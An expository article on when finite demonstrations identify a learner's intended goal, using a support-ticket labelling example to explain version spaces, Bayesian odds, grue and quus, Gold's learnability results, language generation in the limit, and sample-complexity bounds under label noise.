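# When Finite Demonstrations Identify the Intended Goal

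## What does it mean for demonstrations to identify a goal?

In learning from demonstrations, a person supplies recorded examples of the behaviour they want, and a learner (such as a statistical classifier, robot controller or language model) infers from them how to behave in situations the examples did not include. Each example, called a demonstration, is either an input with its correct output or a sequence of states and actions. The method suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can describe, including many in robotics and text classification.

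A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. Statisticians, learning theorists and philosophers of science have all studied when evidence singles out one candidate, and their terms for this overlap.

### A rule for urgent tickets

Suppose a software company asks an employee to label support tickets, and she marks a ticket urgent when the customer cannot use the service. That rule is the intended goal, meaning the rule, task or reward function that the demonstrator has in mind. The learner receives the tickets and their labels, but not the rule.

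Customers who cannot use a service often write that it is down or that there is an outage, so a rule that marks tickets urgent when they contain "down" or "outage" reproduces almost all of her labels. This keyword rule is a rival, meaning another goal that the learner treats as possible. It is a near rival because it behaves like the intended goal on most tickets. Suppose the two disagree on 2% of tickets. For example, "Every page I open gives me an error" is urgent but contains neither word, and "Thanks for fixing yesterday's outage" contains "outage" but doesn't report a problem.

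A learner's hypothesis class is the set of goals it treats as possible. For the tickets, the class might contain just these two rules, every rule of the form "the message contains one of the following words", or everything a large neural network can compute. In practice nobody writes the class down, and the choice of learner determines it implicitly. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) built an artificial task for which they could list the whole class. Each input has seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a rule combines conditions on some of these attributes in a known way, for instance by requiring all the conditions to hold. They told the language models under test how the conditions combine but not how many there are, so the class had to include rules with any number of conditions.

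Two goals are behaviourally equivalent if they prescribe the same behaviour in every situation considered. For example, the rules "contains down or outage" and "does not lack both words" give the same result for every possible ticket. In Liu and colleagues' task, the condition "at least low" holds for every possible value, so adding it to a rule that requires all its conditions does not change the rule's behaviour. They therefore counted equivalent rules as one.

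*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) named the version space, the set of goals in the hypothesis class that agree with every demonstration so far. Each new demonstration eliminates the candidates that conflict with it. A ticket reading "your site is down", labelled urgent, eliminates neither rule. The error-page ticket with the same label eliminates the keyword rule. In the strictest sense, demonstrations identify the intended goal when every goal left in the version space is behaviourally equivalent to it.

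Individual answers often become certain before the rule does, because all the remaining candidates may agree on a given input. Liu and colleagues found that, among the sets of demonstrations that identified the rule, 82.4% of test inputs had only one possible label before the last rival candidate was eliminated. A learner can therefore be right about most new tickets, and with justification, before it knows which rule is behind them.

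How quickly demonstrations rule out a rival goal depends on its separation from the intended goal, meaning how differently the two make the demonstrations look. For yes-or-no labels, the natural measure is the disagreement rate, here 2%. (For numerical data, it is the distance between the means the two goals produce.) The rate depends on how the company picks the tickets as well as on the two rules. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 tickets are urgent, and that the keyword rule misses 12 of these and wrongly flags 8 of the other 900. The rules then disagree on 20 tickets in 1,000, or 2%. If the company instead shows the learner equal numbers of urgent and ordinary tickets, the same rules disagree on 12% of the urgent half and 0.9% of the ordinary half. The overall rate is then about 6.4%, so each demonstration is about three times as likely to distinguish the rules.

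### Weighing labels that may be wrong

Elimination assumes that the employee never slips. If she mislabels 5% of tickets at random, one conflicting label no longer justifies discarding a rule, and the learner has to weigh the evidence. Bayes' rule does this, and for two competing hypotheses the convenient version is the one in odds. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, slightly simplified, it reads

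$$\frac{P[h_1 \mid e]}{P[h_2 \mid e]} = \frac{P[e \mid h_1]}{P[e \mid h_2]} \times \frac{P[h_1]}{P[h_2]}.$$

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after the evidence $e$, and the last factor is the odds before it. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For independent observations, the likelihood ratios multiply.

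Suppose a learner starts out treating the keyword rule as ten times more plausible than the intended one because it is simpler. The two rules agree on 98% of tickets, which have a likelihood ratio of 1 and so don't change the odds. A ticket on which they disagree multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 0.95/0.05, or 19, if its label follows that rule, and divides them by 19 if the label is an error. One correctly labelled ticket of this kind turns odds of 1 to 10 into 1.9 to 1, and a second raises them to about 36 to 1. If the labeller never made errors, the first conflicting label would have probability zero under the keyword rule and would eliminate it, so elimination is the special case of Bayes' rule without noise.

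KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses all this into one number, the average log-likelihood advantage, per observation, of the true distribution $P$ over a rival one $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

On a disputed ticket, the log odds rise by $\ln 19$ with probability 0.95 and fall by the same amount with probability 0.05, an average gain of about 2.65. Only 2% of tickets are disputed and the rest don't change the odds, so the divergence is about 0.053 per ticket. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite when the true rule can produce a label that the rival excludes, as with the flawless labeller.

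### Three questions about whether a goal is learnable

People who ask whether a learner "can" infer the goal from demonstrations may be asking whether unlimited data would determine it, how many demonstrations suffice, or whether a feasible computation can find it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data would determine the goal. A goal is identifiable if the full distribution of the data determines it uniquely, up to stated equivalences, so different goals must produce different distributions. The intended rule and the keyword rule meet this condition because they differ on 2% of an endless stream. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) concerns quantities that meet the condition but still cannot be learned from observed data. In its central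 example, every pair of measurements has the same correlation. If that correlation is positive, it is equivalent to one random shift common to the whole series, and an observer with a single series, however long, cannot tell the shift from a different average.

The sample complexity is the number of demonstrations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, illustrate it with portraits. Most people recognise someone they know from a single picture, so the sample complexity is one, and it rises if the picture is blurred or shows only part of the face. Identifiability sets no upper limit on this number. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives an example from a statistical model of choice under uncertainty, where a set of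 choices between lotteries makes one parameter identifiable. At the study's sample sizes, and with the number of choices held equal, including the lotteries narrowed the interval estimate of that parameter by about 0.8% and left the typical error unchanged.

Some authors have tried to build the practical demand into the definition. In *What can be estimated?* (2019), a quantity is estimable if it is identifiable and varies smoothly enough with the data distribution that a small error in the observed frequencies cannot change the answer much. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) goes further and fixes the sample size, the tolerable error and the desired confidence in advance. Identification then succeeds if a computational search finds an estimator that meets all three requirements.

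The computation is trivial when there are only two ticket rules to test. But if the hypothesis class holds every list of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are more than $10^{33}$ candidates, too many for any computer to test one at a time. Even then, a shortcut may exist. With word lists and flawless labels, one can strike from the vocabulary every word that occurs in an ordinary ticket. The remaining words form a rule that fits all the labels, though it may be much longer than the employee's.

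For other problems nobody has found a shortcut. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, gives the example of a hidden clique. Each pair among $n$ points is connected with probability one half, then $k$ of the points are picked and all connected to one another. An exhaustive search can find the hidden group once $k$ exceeds roughly $2\log_2 n$, but the best known fast algorithms need $k$ to be on the order of $\sqrt{n}$. For a million points, these thresholds are about 40 and about 1,000. When $k$ is between them, the data determine the answer, but no known method finds it in reasonable time. Wein notes that nobody can yet prove such a method impossible, and that these gaps tend to appear when the number of unknowns grows along with the data, but not when a fixed problem simply receives more samples. Choosing from a short list of ticket rules is a fixed problem in this sense,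 but an open-ended search for the employee's rule may not be.

The three questions can also be answered years apart. *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (2026) is about finding the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of points when the observer learns only which region of space each point fell in. For convex regions, the centre is unidentifiable exactly when the regions are parallel slabs, because sliding the cloud along the slabs doesn't change what the observer sees. Researchers had shown in 2021 how few samples are enough, and the 2026 paper supplied a fast algorithm that needs no more samples than that.

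### Known candidates and candidates still to be found

So far the learner has chosen from a list of candidate goals, and the odds it computes are relative to that list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that evidence can push the probability of every listed competitor towards zero without pushing the survivor's absolute probability towards one, since an alternative that nobody has formulated may fit the evidence better. Its example is that doctors may not have identified every disease a patient could have. For the tickets, the unlisted alternative might be "the customer cannot use the service and has a paid account". If the employee has that rule in mind but the learner considers only the other two, it may become very confident in a rule she does not hold. Statisticians call such a hypothesis class misspecified. Prijatelj and colleagues propose checking for this by working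 out how many observations should be enough to verify one of the hypotheses, and noticing when the observations stay atypical of them all.

Discovering the candidate goals is a different task, and it is harder when the data don't show which goal produced them. Suppose two employees label the tickets, one by the intended rule and the other by scanning for keywords, and the company combines their labels in one file without names. The learner now faces a mixture, a distribution made by first drawing a hidden component (here a goal) and then drawing data from it. It has to work out what the components are before it can choose between them. Even if it recovers both rules, it may not learn which one the company wants. Wein also distinguishes detecting that a hidden structure exists from recovering what it is. He admits to blurring the two himself, since the impossibility proof for hidden cliques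 smaller than $2\log_2 n$ concerns detection.

### Close in the data, costly in use

A disagreement rate counts every error equally, even though some errors cost the company far more than others. Suppose a missed urgent ticket costs 2,000 euros in refunds and lost customers, while a false alarm costs 10 euros of somebody's time. Per 1,000 tickets, the keyword rule's 12 misses and 8 false alarms cost 24,080 euros. Another rival that also disagrees on 2% of tickets, but only through false alarms, costs 200 euros. A rival that disagrees on 10% of tickets, again only through false alarms, costs 1,000 euros, about 1/24 as much as the keyword rule, even though it disagrees with the intended goal five times as often.

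Regret is the value lost, as measured by the intended goal, when the learner acts on a rival goal. For tasks with many steps, it is usually defined as the best total reward attainable under the true reward function minus what the learner earns, under that same function, by acting optimally for the reward it inferred. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that over $H$ steps this loss is at most $2H$ times the largest error in the learner's estimate of how good any action is in any state. A disagreement rate is an average over the situations in the demonstrations, so it can be tiny even when this largest error, in some state the demonstrations hardly ever visit, is enormous.

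Long tasks make this worse because mistakes compound. A learner that errs independently on 2% of steps gets through fifty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time, and after a mistake it may reach a situation that no demonstration covered. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) starts from a known bound for this setting. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ per step and the task has $H$ steps, the loss is at most on the order of $\varepsilon H^2$, and never more than $H$. At 2% and ten steps, that is about 2 points out of a possible 10. At fifty steps it is 50 out of 50, so the bound guarantees nothing. The paper also proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the factor $H^2$, even if the expert always acts the same way in the same state.

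With continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove this by constructing two physical systems, each with its own expert. The learner faces one of them but cannot tell which from the demonstrations. Each expert keeps its own system steady and would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match what the expert does in the demonstrations. A learner that does match the expert, using a smooth and deterministic policy, destabilises one of the two systems, where its small errors then grow exponentially. More elaborate policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this failure in this construction. Plain imitation also works, with little compounding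 of errors, if the expert's recorded trajectories are spread widely enough.

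## Can demonstrations settle anything without assumptions about which goals are plausible?

In the ticket example, the learner's hypothesis class left out almost every conceivable rule. If the class includes every rule, demonstrations give the learner no information about new cases. Suppose tickets come in ten kinds, and the employee has labelled one ticket of each of six kinds. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to sort the ten kinds into urgent and ordinary, and 16 of them agree with her labels. For each kind she has not labelled, 8 of these 16 rules classify it as urgent and 8 as ordinary. A learner that treats all 1,024 rules as equally plausible is therefore as unsure about the other four kinds as it was before she labelled any tickets.

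Hardly anyone would treat all those rules alike. Two puzzles from twentieth-century philosophy ask what entitles people to prefer some of them.

### Grue and quus

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is examined before a certain time $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. If $t$ is in the future, every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The same emeralds therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses conflict about every emerald first examined after $t$. Counting the examples that fit a hypothesis therefore can't be enough to justify predicting from it.

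Whether a predicate has a date in its definition depends on which predicates a speaker starts with, so the date in grue's definition is not enough to rule it out. Goodman showed this by adding "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker green is the predicate with the date. Goodman himself favoured predicates that people have long used in predictions, which is a fact about speakers that no one could learn by examining emeralds.

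Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies a similar construction to arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition of his deviant function, quaddition or "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. Kripke's imagined sceptic replies that 5 is the answer that fits her past usage, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that matches addition on all her earlier sums but not on this one. If she appeals to a general instruction she learned for adding, the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that appealing to how she is disposed to answer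 doesn't help either, because the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only at numbers too large for her to have any disposition about.

The two puzzles raise different doubts. Goodman assumes that unexamined emeralds have some colour and asks how the evidence could favour one prediction over another. Kripke's sceptic grants the person perfect memory and full access to her own mind and behaviour, and asks whether any fact about her makes addition the rule she was following. Kripke therefore rejects simplicity as an answer. It might help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic is asking what the fact is.

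In learning from demonstrations, this second doubt applies to the intended goal itself. Suppose the company launches a product that the employee had never heard of when she labelled the tickets. Nothing in her mind at the time may have settled which complaints about it are urgent. If so, there is no answer for a learner to recover. Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, replies that people may say someone means addition once her answers agree with the community's in enough cases. A company can run that check on a labeller or a trained model, but it doesn't cover cases that nobody has compared.

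### What unlimited positive examples can teach

Both puzzles start from a finite number of examples, but in 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could do with an endless supply. In his model, a language is any set of strings. An adversary picks a language from a known class and shows the learner only strings that belong to it, much as a company might hand over good replies to customers and no bad ones. The adversary can show the strings in any order and repeat them, but it must eventually show every string in the language. After each string, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point.

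Gold proved, as stated in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (2021), that no learner given only examples from a language can always eventually settle on the right one if the candidates include all finite languages and at least one infinite one. To see why, suppose the infinite language is all the positive whole numbers and an adversary chooses the examples. The adversary shows 1 over and over until the learner guesses {1}, which it must eventually do because that may be the whole language. The adversary then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then moves on to 3, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails on that finite language. If it makes them all, the adversary shows every positive whole number, and the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

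The goal is identifiable here because the set of all strings shown is the language, but no learner's guesses settle on it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, make the same argument for infinite languages, using arithmetic progressions. Their adversary shows the integers from −1 upwards until the learner guesses "every integer from −1 up", then adds −2 and waits for "every integer from −2 up". The adversary keeps extending the range this way, so the language is all the integers, and the learner never settles on it.

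Positive examples can never contradict a guess that is too broad. A learner must therefore hold back from a broad language until it has some reason to rule out the narrower ones, and in 1980 Dana Angluin characterised the classes in which such a reason always exists. Each language $L$ in the class needs a tell-tale, a finite set $T$ of its own strings such that no language $L'$ in the class satisfies

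$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

Once the learner has seen the tell-tale $T$, no strictly smaller candidate inside $L$ can account for the examples. If the learner is a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists each tell-tale. The learner guesses the first language on its list that contains all the examples and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If a language is too broad, its tell-tale never fully appears, because the true language would then be a smaller candidate containing that tell-tale, which the condition forbids.

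The sets of multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on form an identifiable class. The number $k$ alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of $k$, since any other set in the class that contains $k$ also contains all multiples of $k$. Gold's class fails the test because every finite set of positive numbers is a candidate, so no finite set can be a tell-tale for the infinite language.

Negative examples change the result. If the employee labels ordinary tickets as well as urgent ones, the learner can go through any list of rules in order and keep the first that fits the labels so far. If every possible ticket eventually appears with a correct label, each wrong rule ahead of hers will conflict with some label, and the learner will settle on her rule or an equivalent one. Until then, its predictions depend on the order of the list. For example, if grue comes before green, the learner's forecast is wrong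 until $t$.

### When the choice of examples is itself evidence

Gold's adversary may present examples in the most misleading order. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the effect with two languages, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can identify either in the limit by guessing "even length" until an odd-length string appears. But when the true language is all strings, the adversary can show any number of even-length strings first, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess. Random examples are more informative. If someone draws whole numbers at random from 1 to 100, ten even numbers in a row turn up about once in 1,024 attempts, so ten even numbers are good evidence that something is excluding the odd ones.

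*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) studied this kind of inference with a number game. A hidden computer program accepts some of the numbers under 100. The player sees a few accepted numbers, picked at random, and judges which others the program would accept. People generalised partly by similarity and partly by rule, and tended to shift towards definite rules as they saw more examples.

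If the examples are independent draws from the concept, with every member equally likely, then a hypothesis $h$ with $|h|$ members gives $n$ examples the probability

$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

provided it contains them all, and zero otherwise. Among hypotheses that fit, the smaller ones therefore gain with every example, which is known as the size principle. Suppose the examples are 10, 20 and 30. Among the numbers 1 to 100, "multiples of 10" has 10 members and "even numbers" has 50. The narrower rule gives the examples a probability of $1/10^3$, or 1 in 1,000, and the broader rule $1/50^3$, or 1 in 125,000. The likelihood ratio is 125 to 1. In the words of *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, an online lesson, it would be a "suspicious coincidence" for three random even numbers all to be multiples of 10. A learner that had thought "even numbers" twenty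 times more plausible at the outset would now favour "multiples of 10" by about 6 to 1.

On its own, though, the principle leads to a silly answer. The rule "10, 20, 30 and nothing else" has three members and gives the examples a probability of 1 in 27, which beats "multiples of 10" by 37 to 1. The learner can avoid this answer by using its prior, the plausibility it assigned to each rule before seeing any examples. There are 161,700 sets of three different numbers from 1 to 100, each with its own rule. If the learner gives all these rules together as much prior weight as "multiples of 10", and divides that weight evenly among them, "multiples of 10" beats "10, 20, 30 and nothing else" by more than 4,000 to 1.

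The size principle also cannot distinguish "multiples of 10" from a grue-like rival such as "multiples of 10 up to 50, and above that the numbers ending in 5." Between 1 and 100, both rules have ten members and contain 10, 20 and 30. Their likelihoods are therefore the same, and the learner's preference between them comes entirely from its prior.

The principle fails when the examples are not drawn from the concept. Suppose someone picks numbers from 1 to 100 without regard to the rule and then asks the program about each. If the picks are 10, 20 and 30, both rules accept all three, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The employee's tickets are like this because she labels whatever customers send. Her urgent labels don't favor a narrow rule for being narrow, and the learner has to rely on tickets that the rules label differently.

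It is worse if the learner assumes random draws and is wrong. A demonstrator who has "even numbers" in mind may offer only multiples of 10 because round numbers come to mind first. After ten such examples, a learner relying on the size principle favours the wrong rule by $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, to 1. More examples of the same sort only make it more confident. (A demonstrator who picks examples to be helpful also departs from random sampling, but a learner that knows this can draw stronger conclusions.)

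### Valid new examples without the rule

Some tasks don't require the learner to know the rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's adversary and his positive examples but ask the learner to produce new strings from the language instead of naming it. The learner generates in the limit if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language and is one the adversary has not yet shown. It gets no feedback on whether its strings are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, which covers nearly all the classes where identification fails.

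Their arithmetic progressions show the difference. After seeing two members $i < j$ of the unknown progression, the learner knows that it also contains $j + (j - i)$, $j + 2(j - i)$ and so on. It can produce those numbers without knowing the actual step size or whether the progression also extends downwards. In general, it is safe to produce anything that lies in every candidate consistent with the examples. For a finite list of candidate languages, this strategy always works after a fixed number of distinct examples. One more than the size of the largest finite overlap among any group of candidates is enough, because the candidates consistent with that many examples must have an infinite overlap.

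With an infinite list, the consistent candidates may share nothing beyond the examples, so the general method has to risk producing strings outside the true language. A candidate is critical if it fits the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also fits. At step $t$, the learner finds the last critical candidate among the first $t$ and produces a new string from it. An example will eventually rule out any candidate listed before the true language that doesn't contain all of it. After all such candidates are ruled out, the true language is critical, and every later critical candidate is a subset of it. Once the search also reaches the true language, the learner's strings are valid, even if it is still using the wrong candidate.

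This safety can cost a great deal of coverage. If the true language is all strings, a learner that produces only even-length strings meets the definition for ever, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out, and never produces an odd one. To measure how much a generator covers, researchers rank the strings of the true language $K = \{b_1, b_2, \ldots\}$ and take the lower density of the generator's output $O$:

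$$\underline{d}(O, K) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{|O \cap \{b_1, \ldots, b_n\}|}{n}.$$

If $K$ is the positive whole numbers in order, a generator that produces all the even numbers has density 1/2. A generator that produces only powers of two has density 0; it covers just 20 of the first million numbers.

The original algorithm has density 0 on some lists. In 2025 Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm that always reaches a density of at least 1/8, as *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) recounts. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that the guarantee has since risen to 1/2 for every countable list. No algorithm can do better in general, because the adversary and the generator take turns, and an adversary that usually shows the earliest string neither has used yet will use about half of the strings.

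However, an average over a ranking can hide large gaps. A generator could skip 10 strings in a row, later 100, and later 1,000, and still have density 1 if these gaps were far enough apart. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) adds that no single ranking captures how strings relate to one another, and that language models represent text as points in a space of many dimensions. In such a space, it is natural to ask whether the generator covers every region. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth* proves that, for some lists, any generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large regions of the true language where it produces very little.

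So the theorem helps a learner that can choose its own outputs, such as a program that drafts new replies from a folder of approved ones and can keep to the kinds it is sure of. The ticket classifier doesn't have that choice, because it has to label every ticket that arrives, including those on which the remaining rules disagree. Even for the drafting program, if the list of candidates is infinite, we can't set a date by which the drafts will become reliable.

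### What a preference for simple rules can justify

Probabilities must sum to one, so a learner with infinitely many candidate rules cannot give them all the same positive probability and has to rank some above others. The ranking is usually based on simplicity, but any other ranking could also meet this requirement, including one that puts grue first.

A better argument for simple rules is that there are few of them. Fewer than $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, have a description shorter than 20 binary digits. A rule that disagrees with the intended one on 10% of cases has a chance of $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in ten billion, of fitting 200 random, correctly labelled examples. The chance that any such rule among the million fits all 200 is below 1 in 1,000. If a short rule does fit them all, the learner can therefore expect it to be right on most new cases of the same kind, whether or not the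 world is simple. But the calculation uses only the number of rules, so it would work just as well for a million grue-like rules chosen before seeing the data.

Many scientists have wanted more from simplicity than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity quotes the chemist Lavoisier, who held that if chemistry could be explained without phlogiston, it was "infinitely likely" that phlogiston did not exist. Even if that argument works for nature, it doesn't carry over to what a person wants. The keyword rule for tickets is wrong even though it is simpler than "the customer cannot use the service". Researchers have tried to show that language models favor simple rules, but showing this of a learner would not show that it favors the intended ones.

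Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary, as Goodman's speakers of "grue" and "bleen" illustrate. Suppose one vocabulary makes the green hypothesis ten binary digits shorter than the grue one, another makes it ten digits longer, and each digit halves a rule's prior probability. A learner using the first vocabulary then starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of green, and a learner using the second starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. If labels are wrong 5% of the time, as in the ticket example, three correct labels on disputed cases are enough for both learners to favour the same hypothesis. Without any disputed cases, they will never agree. The employee's own vocabulary is a reasonable choice if people tend to want things they can describe briefly in their own words, but that assumption needs evidence from outside the demonstrations.

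## How many demonstrations does it take to rule out the nearest alternative?

Suppose the learner has a finite list of candidate goals that includes the intended one, and the demonstrations are drawn at random from the cases the learner will face. A demonstration can rule out an alternative only if it shows a case where that alternative and the intended goal call for different behavior. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends mainly on how rare such cases are for the nearest alternative.

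### Flawless labels

If an alternative goal disagrees with the intended goal on a fraction $d$ of cases, one random demonstration fails to rule it out with probability $1-d$, and $n$ independent demonstrations all fail to rule it out with probability $(1-d)^n$. The keyword rule for urgent tickets has $d = 0.02$, so the chance that 100 tickets fail to rule it out is 13%. That chance first falls below 5% at 149 tickets.

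With $N$ rivals, the probability that at least one survives is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is called the union bound. If each rival disagrees with the intended goal on at least a fraction $d$ of cases, that sum is at most $N(1-d)^n$. To keep it below an allowed failure probability $\eta$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\eta)}{-\ln(1-d)}.$$

For $\eta = 0.05$, the formula gives these counts:

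| Number of rivals | $d = 0.2$ | $d = 0.02$ | $d = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 149 | 1,497 |
| 999 | 45 | 491 | 4,947 |
| 999,999 | 76 | 833 | 8,398 |

Going from one rival to nearly a million multiplies the count by less than six, because $N$ enters only through its logarithm. Making the nearest rival ten times closer multiplies the count by about ten, because $-\ln(1-d)$ is close to $d$ when $d$ is small. (A rival with $d = 0$ survives any number of demonstrations.)

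A long list of candidate rules therefore requires few extra demonstrations, but it usually contains very close rivals to the intended rule. If every wrong rule among the more than $10^{33}$ ten-word lists disagreed with the intended rule on at least 2% of tickets, about 4,000 tickets would be enough. But swapping one rare word for another might change the label of only one ticket in 100,000, and ruling out that one rival takes about 300,000 tickets. Learning theorists usually aim for less than ruling out every rival. In "probably approximately correct" learning, the learner should, with probability at least $1-\eta$, end up with a rule that is wrong on less than a chosen fraction of cases. The formula also gives a sufficient number of demonstrations for this aim when $d$ is set to that fraction, though rivals closer than $d$ may remain.

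The union bound can also overestimate how many demonstrations are needed. If 999 rivals all mislabel the same 2% of tickets, the first such ticket eliminates them all, so 149 tickets are enough, rather than 491. Liu and colleagues make this point about their own version of the bound, which covers demonstrations split equally between the two labels. For the tickets, an equal split raises the keyword rule's overall disagreement rate from 2% to about 6.4%, so 44 tickets are enough instead of 149.

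### The cost of wrong labels

Suppose the employee gets 10% of labels wrong at random, so that no single label can eliminate a rule. On a disputed ticket, her label matches the intended rule with probability 0.9 and the keyword rule with probability 0.1. A learner does best by comparing the likelihood of all the labels under each rule, which here means counting how many of her labels on disputed tickets match each one.

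How often this count misleads depends on how much the two distributions of labelled tickets overlap. The squared Hellinger distance measures the opposite of overlap:

$$h^2(P,Q) = 1 - \sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If two rules disagree on a fraction $d$ of tickets and the labeller errs at rate $r$, it equals $d\left(\sqrt{1-r}-\sqrt{r}\right)^2$, which for the tickets is $0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.008$. The overlap, $1-h^2$, multiplies across independent demonstrations. When the two rules are equally plausible at the outset, the probability of choosing the wrong one is at most half the total overlap:

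$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-h^2)^n = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.992^n.$$

This falls below 5% at 287 tickets. With flawless labels, 114 tickets are enough, so labeling errors make the guaranteed count about two and a half times as large. (The figure is 114 rather than 149 because a learner that has seen no disputed ticket can guess between the two rules and be right half the time.) At an error rate of 40%, the guaranteed count rises to about 5,700 tickets.

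The exact long-run rate comes from a closely related quantity, the Chernoff information,

$$C(P,Q) = -\ln \min_{0 \le s \le 1} \sum_x P(x)^s\, Q(x)^{1-s}.$$

The best learner's probability of error shrinks roughly like $e^{-nC}$. When errors are equally likely in both directions, as here, the minimum is at $s = 1/2$ and $C = -\ln(1-h^2)$, or about 0.008 per ticket. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, recount that distinguishing equally plausible hypotheses takes $\ln(1/\eta)/h^2$ observations, up to a constant factor.

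For longer lists, Angluin and Laird analysed a simple procedure in 1988, which is to pick the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why it works. If a rule is wrong on a fraction $R$ of cases, it disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

$$r + R\,(1-2r).$$

As long as $r$ is below one half, a better rule still disagrees with the labels less often, but the noise shrinks the gaps between rules. With 10% errors, the intended rule disagrees with 10% of the labels and the keyword rule with 11.6%, a gap of 1.6 percentage points compared with 2 without noise.

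Angluin and Laird's original bound requires about 83,000 tickets for 1,000 candidates, because it allows for estimating each candidate's disagreement rate to within half that gap. Far fewer are enough, since a labelling error on a ticket where two candidates agree counts equally against both and doesn't affect the comparison. Applying the Hellinger bound to each rival separately and adding up the results gives 1,233 tickets. The first method needs on the order of $1/d^2$ demonstrations, where $d$ is the separation, and the second needs on the order of $1/d$, an improvement that Diochnos credits to later work by Laird.

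The learner doesn't need to know the error rate $r$ to pick the best candidate, but it does need an upper limit on $r$ to know when it has enough labels. It can get this limit from the data, because the intended rule should disagree with about a fraction $r$ of the labels. In the procedure Diochnos describes, the learner first guesses that the rate is at most 1/4 and accepts the guess if the best candidate disagrees with less than 1/8 of a fresh sample. Otherwise it tries 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, with a larger sample each time.

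Real mistakes are not spread evenly, since people find some cases harder than others. Diochnos shows that an adversary who can flip labels, but only on a random fraction $r$ of examples, makes learning statistically no harder than random errors at the same rate. An adversary who can also replace the tickets does much more damage. Suppose two rules disagree on 2% of tickets, and the adversary controls just under 2% of the sample (0.02/1.02). It can fill its share with wrongly labeled disputed tickets, so that each label appears equally often on disputed tickets. The sample then looks the same whichever rule the employee has in mind, so collecting more tickets under the same conditions never helps.

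### What no learner can beat

These counts are sufficient, but a better learner might need fewer demonstrations. Lucien Le Cam's two-point method gives a lower bound on how many any learner needs. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains that the method uses two possible truths that have very different implications but produce nearly indistinguishable data. Any learner that reliably recovered the truth could also be used to test which of the two is true, so if no test can tell them apart, no learner can reliably recover the truth.

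The inequality behind the method, as given in *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014), is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P^n, Q^n)\right),$$

again for two equally plausible candidates. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. It applies here to whole samples of $n$ tickets. An error probability of 5% therefore requires a total variation distance of at least 0.9. Since that distance can't exceed $\sqrt{1-(1-h^2)^{2n}}$, a learner facing 10% label errors needs at least 104 tickets, however it uses them.

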